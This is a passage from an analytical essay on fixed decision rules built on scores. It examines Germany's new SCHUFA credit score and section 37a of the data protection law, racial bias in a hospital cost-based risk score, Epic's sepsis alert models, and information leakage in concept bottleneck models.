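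During the transition, a consumer can calculate a score by adding up twelve numbers and then apply to a bank that uses a different one. Even if SCHUFA's forecast is right, 75 of its 100 largest customers will start 2027 without the score that consumers can recalculate. The promise that both sides see the same number does not yet hold for those customers' applicants.

### Scores that fell without a change in behaviour

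The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, examined cases that people had brought to its members' advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people reported that their rating had dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable" although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One man with no debts and more than 300,000 euros available felt wronged by his score of 695. Another said the old system had raised his rating one day and the new one had cut it sharply the next (vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026)).

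These accounts resemble the model update in the loan example, where applicants crossed the cut-off because the scoring model had changed, although their circumstances were the same. But a lower label doesn't show that anyone became less likely to get a loan. SCHUFA says the old and new values are not directly comparable, and a lender that switches has to choose a new cut-off. If a person's rank among all consumers stayed the same and the lender adjusted its cut-off to match, only the label would have changed.

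We also cannot tell from these cases how common the problem was, either among people seeking advice or in the population. vzbv itself warns of this, because advisers wrote up the cases for being especially striking. People whose rating rose had little reason to visit an advice centre. Measuring the effect would require calculating both scores for the same large group and comparing the decisions each would produce.

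The cases are more useful as evidence about explanations. Several people asked SCHUFA why their score had changed and received only general information about the method, or no reply. A table of points can show how a total of 695 was reached, but not why it is lower than the earlier rating, because the calculation behind that rating was never public.

Other complaints were possible only because people could now see the criteria. Some people objected to losing points for moving house, for changing banks to avoid fees, or for never having needed a credit card. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risks. Each criterion may still predict default, even if it describes something that is no one's fault. But people who can read a score may reject the policy in it, which is a more specific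 objection than saying they don't understand the score.

Some consumers felt pressure to act on what they had read, for example by staying with an expensive provider to protect their score. Keeping an unused credit card is cheap and doesn't make anyone a safer borrower, so consumers could manipulate that criterion in the way described earlier. The complaints don't show that the criterion has become worse at predicting who repays.

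### What section 37a requires

In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court had also seriously doubted that section 31 of the German data protection act, the only provision that might have authorised credit scoring, was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. On 17 April 2026, the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, voted to replace section 31 with a new section 37a, which took effect on 20 November. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report, contains the wording and the official reasons.

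Section 37a creates an exception to the ban in Article 22, but only for scores that meet its conditions. Companies may not calculate them from:

- a person's age, sex or name;
- especially sensitive data, such as health or religion;
- data from social networks;
- payments into and out of bank accounts;
- addresses.

The old law had allowed address data as long as it was not the only data used. The committee concluded that this did too little against discrimination and was easy to get around. While the bill was still before parliament, Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, criticised the absolute ban on address data and said the draft failed to provide legal certainty.

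Because of the ban on payment data, the bank in the loan example could not rely on section 37a to use its model, which may process several years of account transactions. The bank could still try to rely on another exception in Article 22, such as the applicant's explicit consent. The AfD, an opposition party, argued in committee that consumers would agree to share the prohibited data in return for better terms. This is a plausible weakness, because someone who urgently needs a loan would find it hard to refuse.

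Removing a fact from the calculation can leave in other facts associated with it. A 22-year-old cannot have held a credit card for fifteen years, so a criterion based on the age of the oldest card will tend to favour older people even though the score leaves out age. One person who complained to an advice centre was trying to correct the length of time at an address. The wording of section 37a leaves unclear whether this counts as address data.

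Companies that produce scores must also explain them in plain language on request. They have to disclose the data and criteria they used, the weights of those that affect the score most, how informative the particular score is, and who received it. They must keep the necessary records for a year. These rules go further than the GDPR, under which the Federal Court of Justice found no right to learn how informative a score is.

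Both that duty and the one on weights may prove hard to enforce. In October the same court had found Dresden's order too vague because it referred to the criteria that influence the score "most" and to the score's informative value. The new section uses nearly the same wording. The committee suggests that companies could meet the second duty by publishing a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who pay from people who don't, and by comparing the person's score with those of other groups. But a Gini coefficient describes the whole scoring system, so it would be the same for every applicant and would not show whether the system had misjudged one of them.

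People may also contest a decision based on a score, give their own view and have a human decide. According to the committee, they can use these rights against a company only for decisions that company made itself. An applicant may therefore have to challenge the score with SCHUFA and the refusal with the bank.

The Bundestag committee estimated how much work this would cause. It assumed that credit bureaus receive eight million enquiries a year in total, that 5% of people get a less than positive answer, and that 5% of those contest it, for a total of 20,000 challenges. At 15 minutes each, these would take 5,000 hours a year, or roughly three full-time employees for the whole industry. Fifteen minutes may be enough to find a mistaken entry, but it leaves little time to consider whether an accurate entry gives a misleading picture of the person.

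The reach of section 37a depends on the question Genicot raised about the CJEU's ruling. The joint body of Germany's data protection authorities decided on 26 November 2026 that the section applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22 (Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026)). Companies that use scores in other ways still need a legal basis for processing the data. If they rely on their own legitimate interests, they should take account of the reasons behind the list of prohibited data. But the list does not bind them automatically, so a lender that gives a score less weight may face looser limits on the data used to calculate it.

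### Which kinds of control returned

An applicant whose lender has switched to the new score can now predict that score, which is one input to the lender's decision. The decision itself is harder to predict, because the lender also considers its own information and the points table doesn't include the lender's cut-off. Under the old arrangement, the applicant didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score or what the bank required, and the published points explain only the score.

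Readability helps most with checking the input. Someone who sees the points for each criterion can notice that SCHUFA has the wrong date for a move or a credit card. Correcting the error may take longer. In one case vzbv describes, SCHUFA would change the age of an address only if the person supplied an official certificate of residence, for which the authorities charge a fee. Bank clerks can also discuss the individual criteria with a customer instead of having to defend an unexplained percentage.

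Control over the policy has moved only slightly. SCHUFA still chooses the criteria and the points, and lenders still choose their cut-offs. Parliament has barred the model from using some kinds of data, a form of public control that no single bank could have exercised. If SCHUFA revises the points, some applicants will again cross a lender's cut-off even though the lender hasn't changed it, but with a published table, both the lender and the applicant can at least see what changed.

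Correcting a single case depends on a human who is willing to depart from the points table. One person asked SCHUFA to review a score, and SCHUFA replied that it was correct and could not be changed. If every entry was accurate, that answer was consistent with the scoring method, because a sum of points cannot account for an unusual explanation. The new right to a human decision could allow a reviewer to consider one, but the law does not say when the reviewer should disregard an accurate total. vzbv has asked lawmakers to create an effective procedure for hardship cases.

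Outsiders also still have difficulty discovering when the system is going wrong. Consumers can see their own points, but they would need many people's scores and repayment records to find out whether a criterion works or whether the score treats one group too harshly. In May 2026 the federal government told members of parliament that it had no information on how many credit bureau entries were wrong, and referred them to the state data protection authorities (Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026)). The government is funding a study, due to run until the end of 2026, of what a fair and open credit scoring system would require, including a comparison with European countries where public bodies run the scoring.

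## Hospital risk scores with automatic cut-offs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large American teaching hospital. They compared each patient's risk score with the diagnoses, laboratory results and medical bills of the following year. Outsiders studying credit scores usually lack this combination of many people's scores and their later outcomes.

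The hospital used the score, which a company supplied, to choose patients for a care-management programme that gives people with complex illnesses more appointments and extra attention from dedicated nurses. The hospital applied two cut-offs. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who received information from the patient's records and considered whether the programme would help. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year.

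### How a cut-off on cost became a cut-off on illness

The upper cut-off, which offered the programme to the top 3%, was easy to understand. The important choice was to have the score predict how much a patient's care would cost in the next year. The supplier's model predicted this from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race. The programme was meant for people with serious health needs, so cost was a proxy for illness. It was convenient because sicker people usually receive more care and insurers already record what that care costs.

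The proxy fails when a health system spends different amounts on equally ill people. As a simplification, suppose a patient's cost is the number of chronic conditions, h, multiplied by the spending per condition, m. A cut-off of c on cost then selects patients for whom

h × m > c, or equivalently h > c / m

In an invented example with a cut-off of $32,000, a patient whose care costs $8,000 per condition needs more than four conditions to qualify, while one whose care costs $6,400 per condition needs more than five. A cut-off based on cost therefore requires patients who receive less care per condition to be sicker before they qualify.

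Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference. Possible reasons include problems with transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. The health system also spent less on specialists for Black patients and more on their emergency visits and dialysis.

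As a result, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. They also tended to have more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Yet the score was well calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A supplier that tested only how well the model predicted cost would have found little wrong.

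### Who would have qualified under a different target

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better model would probably not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year a model would have to predict. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three models on the same kind of claims data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

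| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but that group accounted for less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wanted to find its most expensive patients could defend the cost model, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money. Choosing between the models means deciding whom the programme is for, and the supplier had made that decision before the hospital applied any cut-off.

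### What a reader of the rule could have noticed

Reading the rule would not have revealed the problem, and a list of the model's inputs might have been falsely reassuring because race wasn't on it. Even the model's full formula would mostly have shown how past diagnoses and costs predict future costs, as the supplier intended.

The most useful clue was the model's target, which was publicly known. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Someone who put these two facts together could have suspected the bias.

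Measuring it required scores and health records for the same people. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the hospital, which had both, and contacted the supplier only after finishing their analysis. They note that most researchers who study commercial algorithms lack this access.

The hospital could not have solved the problem by moving its cut-off. In the simulation, correcting the gap in illness raised the share of Black patients at every cut-off above the 50th percentile.

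### What the doctors' review changed

The doctors' review could have corrected the bias. People also had some influence over whether the highest-scoring patients enrolled, since 3% of the sample scored above the upper cut-off but only 1.3% of the sample enrolled.

Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had filled the same places at random from patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors could therefore have corrected much of the imbalance without changing any scores.

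Doctors may have had good reasons to pass over some very ill patients, such as when the programme would not have helped them. Administrative rules also affected who could join. But the review did little to correct this fault, because doctors considered one patient at a time, and nobody can see an average difference of one chronic condition between two groups by reading a single file.

The supplier could do much more. It repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to test a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used stored data, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients later received help.

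### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

A wrong proxy also weakened a score that triggers alerts for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the cut-off at which staff receive an alert. Many hospitals chose 5 or 6, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*. The fixed rule determines only whether the alert goes out, and doctors still decide on treatment.

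In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, meaning a test on patients whose data its developers did not use. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With a cut-off of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

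The study also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. Random scores would average 50%. Epic's model reached 63%, below the 76% to 83% the company had reported, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when doctors intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that doctors sometimes miss sepsis, so a model trained this way learns to predict the cases they recognise. He criticised Epic's definition as imprecise but did not think the company had miscalculated.

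The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study that tested how much this mattered, using data on 77,000 adults. Discrimination was 87% when the researchers counted scores from the entire hospital stay, including those from after treatment began, when an early warning was no longer useful. It was only 47%, slightly worse than guessing, for scores from before treatment.

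The same cut-off could also produce very different numbers of alerts as patients changed. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the increase may have been appropriate, because the remaining patients were sicker. But Singh suspected that the model had also become less accurate, because these patients differed from those it was trained on.

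Frequent false alarms can lead staff to stop responding. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as to the model.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022 and changed its target to Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and organ damage. The company said this definition had not existed when it developed the first model, and that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped choose the new target (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals can also train the new version on data from their own past patients.

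Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Discrimination was 82% to 92% for the new version and 65% to 84% for the old one. The new version still reached 80% to 90% when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, so it depends much less on what doctors already suspect.

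The next table shows the cut-off each health system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases and how many of the flagged patients would have sepsis.

| Health system | Cut-off needed | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 35 | 20% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 37 | 25% |

A hospital therefore can't safely copy another's rule. If Michigan adopted Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

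Even 60% overstates how many patients would get an early warning. The new version can't produce reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Staff could not see the scores, so the alerts could not affect the results by changing treatment. A cut-off of 9 flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases.

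About 11% of the flagged patients in the new study had sepsis, close to the 12% in the 2021 study, even though sepsis was less than half as common in the new study. Flagged patients were about four times as likely to have sepsis as patients overall, compared with less than twice as likely in 2021. But at every cut-off, at least half of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues also showed that their results depended on the definition of sepsis. The same visits included 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition used for public health monitoring, and 2,366 under the definition based on federal quality standards. Discrimination ranged from 85% to 94% across definitions.

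The new target still depends partly on doctors. Wong and colleagues' automatic method counted a case only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both missed a patient's sepsis, the study would record the lack of an alert as correct.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A 2026 review of outside tests found that the sepsis model's average discrimination was only 65%, and Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That is a fair defence of the new version, but the result still matters for hospitals using the old one.

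### Whether the alerts help patients

An imprecise alert may still be useful if checking a patient is quick and a missed case could be fatal. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* examined 101,138 hospital stays before and after one health system began showing staff the Epic sepsis scores. Afterwards, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, which is some evidence that false alarms don't lead to overtreatment.

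However, the study compared results from about four months when the scores were visible with a prediction based on the previous 14 months. Any other improvement in care during those four months would also have made the scores look beneficial.

The automatic response to a score may matter as much as the score itself. The American hospital group RWJBarnabas Health linked a different Epic score, which warns that a patient is getting worse, directly to its rapid response teams. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that a study associated this arrangement with 18% lower mortality. In such a system, the fixed rule ensures that someone examines the patient, and a false alarm mainly takes up the team's time.

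### Testing one score instead of many judgements

Defenders of input-only designs can argue that a single score is easier to test and correct than the judgements of many people. A hospital can store every score and later compare it with what happened to the patient. If doctors chose patients without a score, their reasons would often go unrecorded, and a hospital that found a bias would have to change each doctor's habits.

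The care-management programme strongly supports the part about correction. Changing the model's target removed most of the measured bias in a test, while the doctors' review had barely affected it. The sepsis model also improved after outsiders criticised it. The part about testing is less convincing, because researchers can test people's decisions too, as Obermeyer and colleagues did by comparing the doctors' choices with random selection.

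Both cases also show that a test can miss a model's fault if it uses the same proxy as the model. The care-management score accurately predicted cost, and Epic's first model did fairly well by Epic's own definition of sepsis. Researchers found the problems only when they tested the scores against a different outcome. Choosing that outcome requires a judgement about what the score is for, which can't be derived from the data alone.

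A wrong target also affects every patient the model scores, whereas some mistakes differ from doctor to doctor and partly cancel out. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the sepsis model when the first large outside test of it appeared, about three years after its release.

The people who set the rule often can't correct the score. If a score predicts the cost of a patient's care, moving the cut-off won't make it measure illness. To get a score that does, a hospital needs the supplier to change what the model predicts, or the data and staff to build its own model.

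Hospitals are still well placed to find such faults, because they hold both the scores and the health records. Before adopting a cut-off, a hospital could compare how ill patients from different groups are at that score, using a measure of illness that the model was not trained to predict. It could repeat the comparison whenever the supplier updates the model or the mix of patients changes.

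## Models that must decide through human-named concepts

Computer scientists have built a laboratory version of the input-only design, called a concept bottleneck model, and measured what information gets through the inputs to the decision. A neural network first turns an image or other raw data into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "wing colour" or "bone spur". A second, usually much simpler stage then decides from those scores alone. In terms of the loan rule D = f(x, s), the model has no checked facts x, and s is the list of named scores.

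Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea and applied it to two tasks. One model graded the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also use. Another identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no features. For the birds, the second stage was a weighted sum of the concept scores. For the knees, it was a small neural network, so even this design was not fully readable.

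Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways:

- Separately: the first stage learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns to decide from the true concepts that people recorded.
- In sequence: the first stage learns the concepts, and the second then learns from the first stage's scores.
- Jointly: both stages learn at once, minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts), where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

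The table compares them with an ordinary network that has no named concepts. The X-ray error is the typical distance between the predicted grade and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| In sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using named concepts did not lower accuracy on the knee task, but lowered it by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on the bird task. It also made the models somewhat less reliant on irrelevant clues. When Koh and colleagues showed each species against one type of background in training and another in the test, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the concept models 48% to 50%. Many species share a feature such as a black wing, so the training images showed each feature against many backgrounds.

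### Correcting a concept by hand

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change that score, and the second stage recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray model's error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of features before it improved much. Koh and colleagues assumed that whoever makes the correction is always right, which they acknowledge is optimistic.

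The separately trained X-ray model was slightly worse than the other two before any correction but the best of the three once all ten concepts were correct. One joint model, trained with a very low λ of 0.01, became slightly less accurate when given the true concepts. Its second stage had evidently come to rely on information in the scores other than the concepts they were named after.

### Information that the names do not mention

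Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information about the answer that the concept itself does not contain. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a simple example. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts cannot distinguish them. But the first stage could learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. Both scores would remain high, as they should, and the second stage could identify the animal from the difference between them.

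Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by cutting the X-ray model down to one concept at a time and comparing its error with that of a model given the concept's true value. If a score carried only what its name describes, it should predict the grade about as well as the true value does. The models given true values had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts, so a score named for one concept predicted the grade nearly as well as all ten scores together. Separately trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, much like those given the true values.

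Margeloiu and colleagues also used methods that mark which parts of an image affect a score. The score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. This was true of separately trained models too. They warn, however, that such methods may be unsuited to these models.

Leakage can also occur when the first stage has no reason to encode the final answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to answer "Is it a 4?" and "Is it a 5?" about handwritten digits, using a collection that contained neither. The correct answer to both questions was always no, which is useless for telling odd digits from even ones. A second network was then trained to tell odd from even using the two scores. It should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. The scores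 varied with the main differences in the digits' shapes, and the second network learned to use that variation.

Another of their experiments shows how a model can make up for a missing concept. Each case consisted of three independent numbers, and the task was to tell whether at least two were positive. Someone who knows the signs of only two numbers can answer with certainty when those signs agree, which happens half the time, and must otherwise guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore

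0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

A jointly trained model with scores for only those two signs exceeded 90%. Each score also partly predicted the sign of the third number, which was not supposed to reach the model's second stage.

### How much a score can carry

A score in whole numbers from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to log₂(101), or about 6.7, bits of information. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit. An input reaches its limit only if all its values are equally common. An answer that is "yes" in 10% of cases carries about 0.47 bits.

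Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits. Two whole-number scores from 0 to 100 can hold 13.3 bits, so in principle they could encode the species whatever the scores were called.

A cut-off removes most of this room for hidden information. If scores of 50 or more become "yes", a fur score of 91 and a tail score of 88 give the same answers as 88 and 91, so the scores can no longer carry the hidden message about cats and dogs. Under the loan rule, default scores of 3% and 19% also give the same answer.

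But many yes-or-no answers together can still carry a lot of information. The bird model's 112 features can carry up to 112 bits, far more than the 7.6 needed. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts, each recording only which side of a randomly placed boundary an image fell on. A network had to tell odd digits from even ones using these concepts, either as yes-or-no answers or as another network's scores.

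| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no answers | Accuracy with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

Yes-or-no answers about a hundred concepts that meant nothing to a person still raised accuracy from 50% to 78%. Replacing those answers with scores for the same concepts raised it to 92%, not far below the 99% of a network that saw the images.

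A cut-off also cannot ensure that the remaining bit represents what its name describes. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues set each species' features by majority vote, so if most crows had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some photographs are therefore labelled with features that aren't visible in them, for instance because something hides that part of the bird. A network can match such a label by recognising the species, so its "yes" for "white throat" may mean that the bird looks like a species that usually has one. The care-management score had a similar fault, because it measured cost when the hospital wanted to measure illness.

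For applicants who pass the bank's other two tests, that one bit alone determines the decision. The cut-off limits how much detail gets through without limiting how much the remaining detail can affect the decision.

### What it costs to keep the stages apart

Joint training rewards the first stage for putting the answer into the scores. Training in sequence removes that reward, but the second stage can still learn from accidental patterns in the scores, as it did with the missing 4s and 5s. In separate training, the second stage is trained only on true concepts, so it can't learn those patterns. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that separate training may be the only one of the three methods that achieves the goals of concept bottleneck models.

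Training the two stages separately often lowers accuracy because the second stage cannot adapt to the first stage's mistakes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) gives this as the reason separate training with yes-or-no concepts performs worse. Havasi and colleagues measured the tradeoff on the bird photographs. In the table, a model's feature predictions count as correct only if all 112 are right for the same bird.

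| Model | All features correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, separate training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no answers | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no answers, predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the second row named the right species for 82% of the birds but almost never described a bird correctly, so good results don't show that such a system's descriptions are right. The network in the last row uses its earlier answers when it predicts the next feature, so it can learn that an animal with scales will not also have fur. This nearly closed the gap in accuracy while keeping the yes-or-no answers.

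The birds' features were enough to identify the species, but real lists of concepts often leave something out. Havasi and colleagues therefore add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no values that the first stage can use for whatever the list lacks. The user can switch the channel off when a decision must rest on the named concepts alone. On a hospital task, the complete system took about 19 times as long to train as a simple model with scores.

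Havasi and colleagues found that correcting concepts still worked with the side channel in place. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), by contrast, argues that side channels make a model harder to read and correct, and that even yes-or-no answers can leak information through concepts irrelevant to the task.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage makes these models impractical, because a complete list of concepts is rare. A separately trained model with only 22 bird concepts identified 48% of the birds. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed values identified 73%, and predicted the concepts almost equally well.

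Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second model to give good answers when all its concepts are correct, and the model improved when it received corrections. The two models also mostly agreed on which concepts mattered, sharing on average 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species. Two separately trained models that differed only in their random starting points shared about as many. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model.

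This argument is strong for a bird guide but weaker for an organisation that chose named inputs so that it could answer for its decisions, because the 25 points of extra accuracy come from 500 values that nobody can name. A bank could not tell a refused applicant which of those values had made the difference.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting only some of a model's concepts can make it perform worse than correcting none. Espinosa Zarlenga's method trains models for the case where someone corrects every concept, but a busy person will correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues built models with 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of these sequences, the model at some point performed worse on average than if nobody had corrected anything.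 A new training method that penalises such setbacks reduced the share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

Most of the setbacks were small, and the models usually did better once every concept was correct. But a reviewer who corrects only some of the errors cannot assume that the decision has improved. Verghese and colleagues explain that the second stage learns to rely on particular combinations of concept scores and unnamed values, including the errors in them, so correcting one score can produce a combination that was not in its training data.

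### Measuring leakage

Researchers can estimate leakage by comparing a score with the true concept. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use this formula:

leakage = max(0, [I(score, answer) − I(concept, answer)] / H(answer))

H is the information needed to identify the answer, and I is how much of it the score or the true concept provides. Suppose naming a bird's species takes 7.6 bits, knowing whether it has a white throat provides 0.8 of them, and the model's score for "white throat" provides 1.6. (The last two figures are invented.) The leakage is (1.6 − 0.8) / 7.6, or about 0.11.

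A model can have low leakage without deciding through its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four types of model and found average leakage of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.11 for the leakiest type. One type had almost none (0.002), but only because it predicted the answer directly from the image and not from its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage differently, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The labels then contain no information about the images, so a model that decides through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. The paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage, while an existing model whose final layer reads continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

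Alshami and colleagues find that the basic tradeoff remains in late 2026. Models that give each concept a score leak more than models that use yes-or-no concepts, but the yes-or-no models are often less accurate and harder to train. Models that predict their concepts more accurately tend to leak less. But even models with accurate concepts often base them on the wrong part of the image, as Margeloiu and colleagues had suspected five years earlier.

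### Named concepts in language models

According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of language models. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models lose accuracy when their list of concepts is incomplete. One remedy it covers is to add a side channel that developers train to contain no information about the named concepts, so that those concepts cannot affect the output through it.

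Another approach is to name far more concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts, and sets a goal of millions. Nobody could check that many scores for each decision. The model adds up the concepts' contributions, so a reader could check only the largest, but would have to trust that the thousands of small ones do not matter.

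Some designs change the second stage. *Chat-CBM* (2025) uses a language model to decide from the named concepts, so people can add or remove concepts or give advice in ordinary words. This makes the system easier to correct, but its decisions no longer follow a rule that people can read.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of scores with a written description of the image, and a separate program classifies the image from the text. Captions are easy to read, but they can hold a lot of information. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry up to 20 × log₂(1,000), or about 199 bits, as much as thirty scores from 0 to 100. Real sentences carry less, because some words are much more likely than others. The two stages are kept independent, so nothing rewards hiding the answer in the text. But the classifier still learns from the captions and could pick up accidental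 patterns in their wording.

### How far the comparison with a bank's rule holds

An institution usually writes its rule by hand and does not train it together with the model that supplies its inputs. This is closest to separate training, the safest of the three methods. The most dramatic results from joint training do not apply to a rule that only tests whether a score is below 20%, because such a rule cannot learn to compare the last digits of two scores.

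The separation can weaken over time. If the bank chooses its cut-off from how applicants with different scores turned out, it is fitting the rule to the way the model scores people, much as in sequential training. A supplier that adjusts its model until customers like the results their own rules produce comes closer to joint training, even if nobody intends it.

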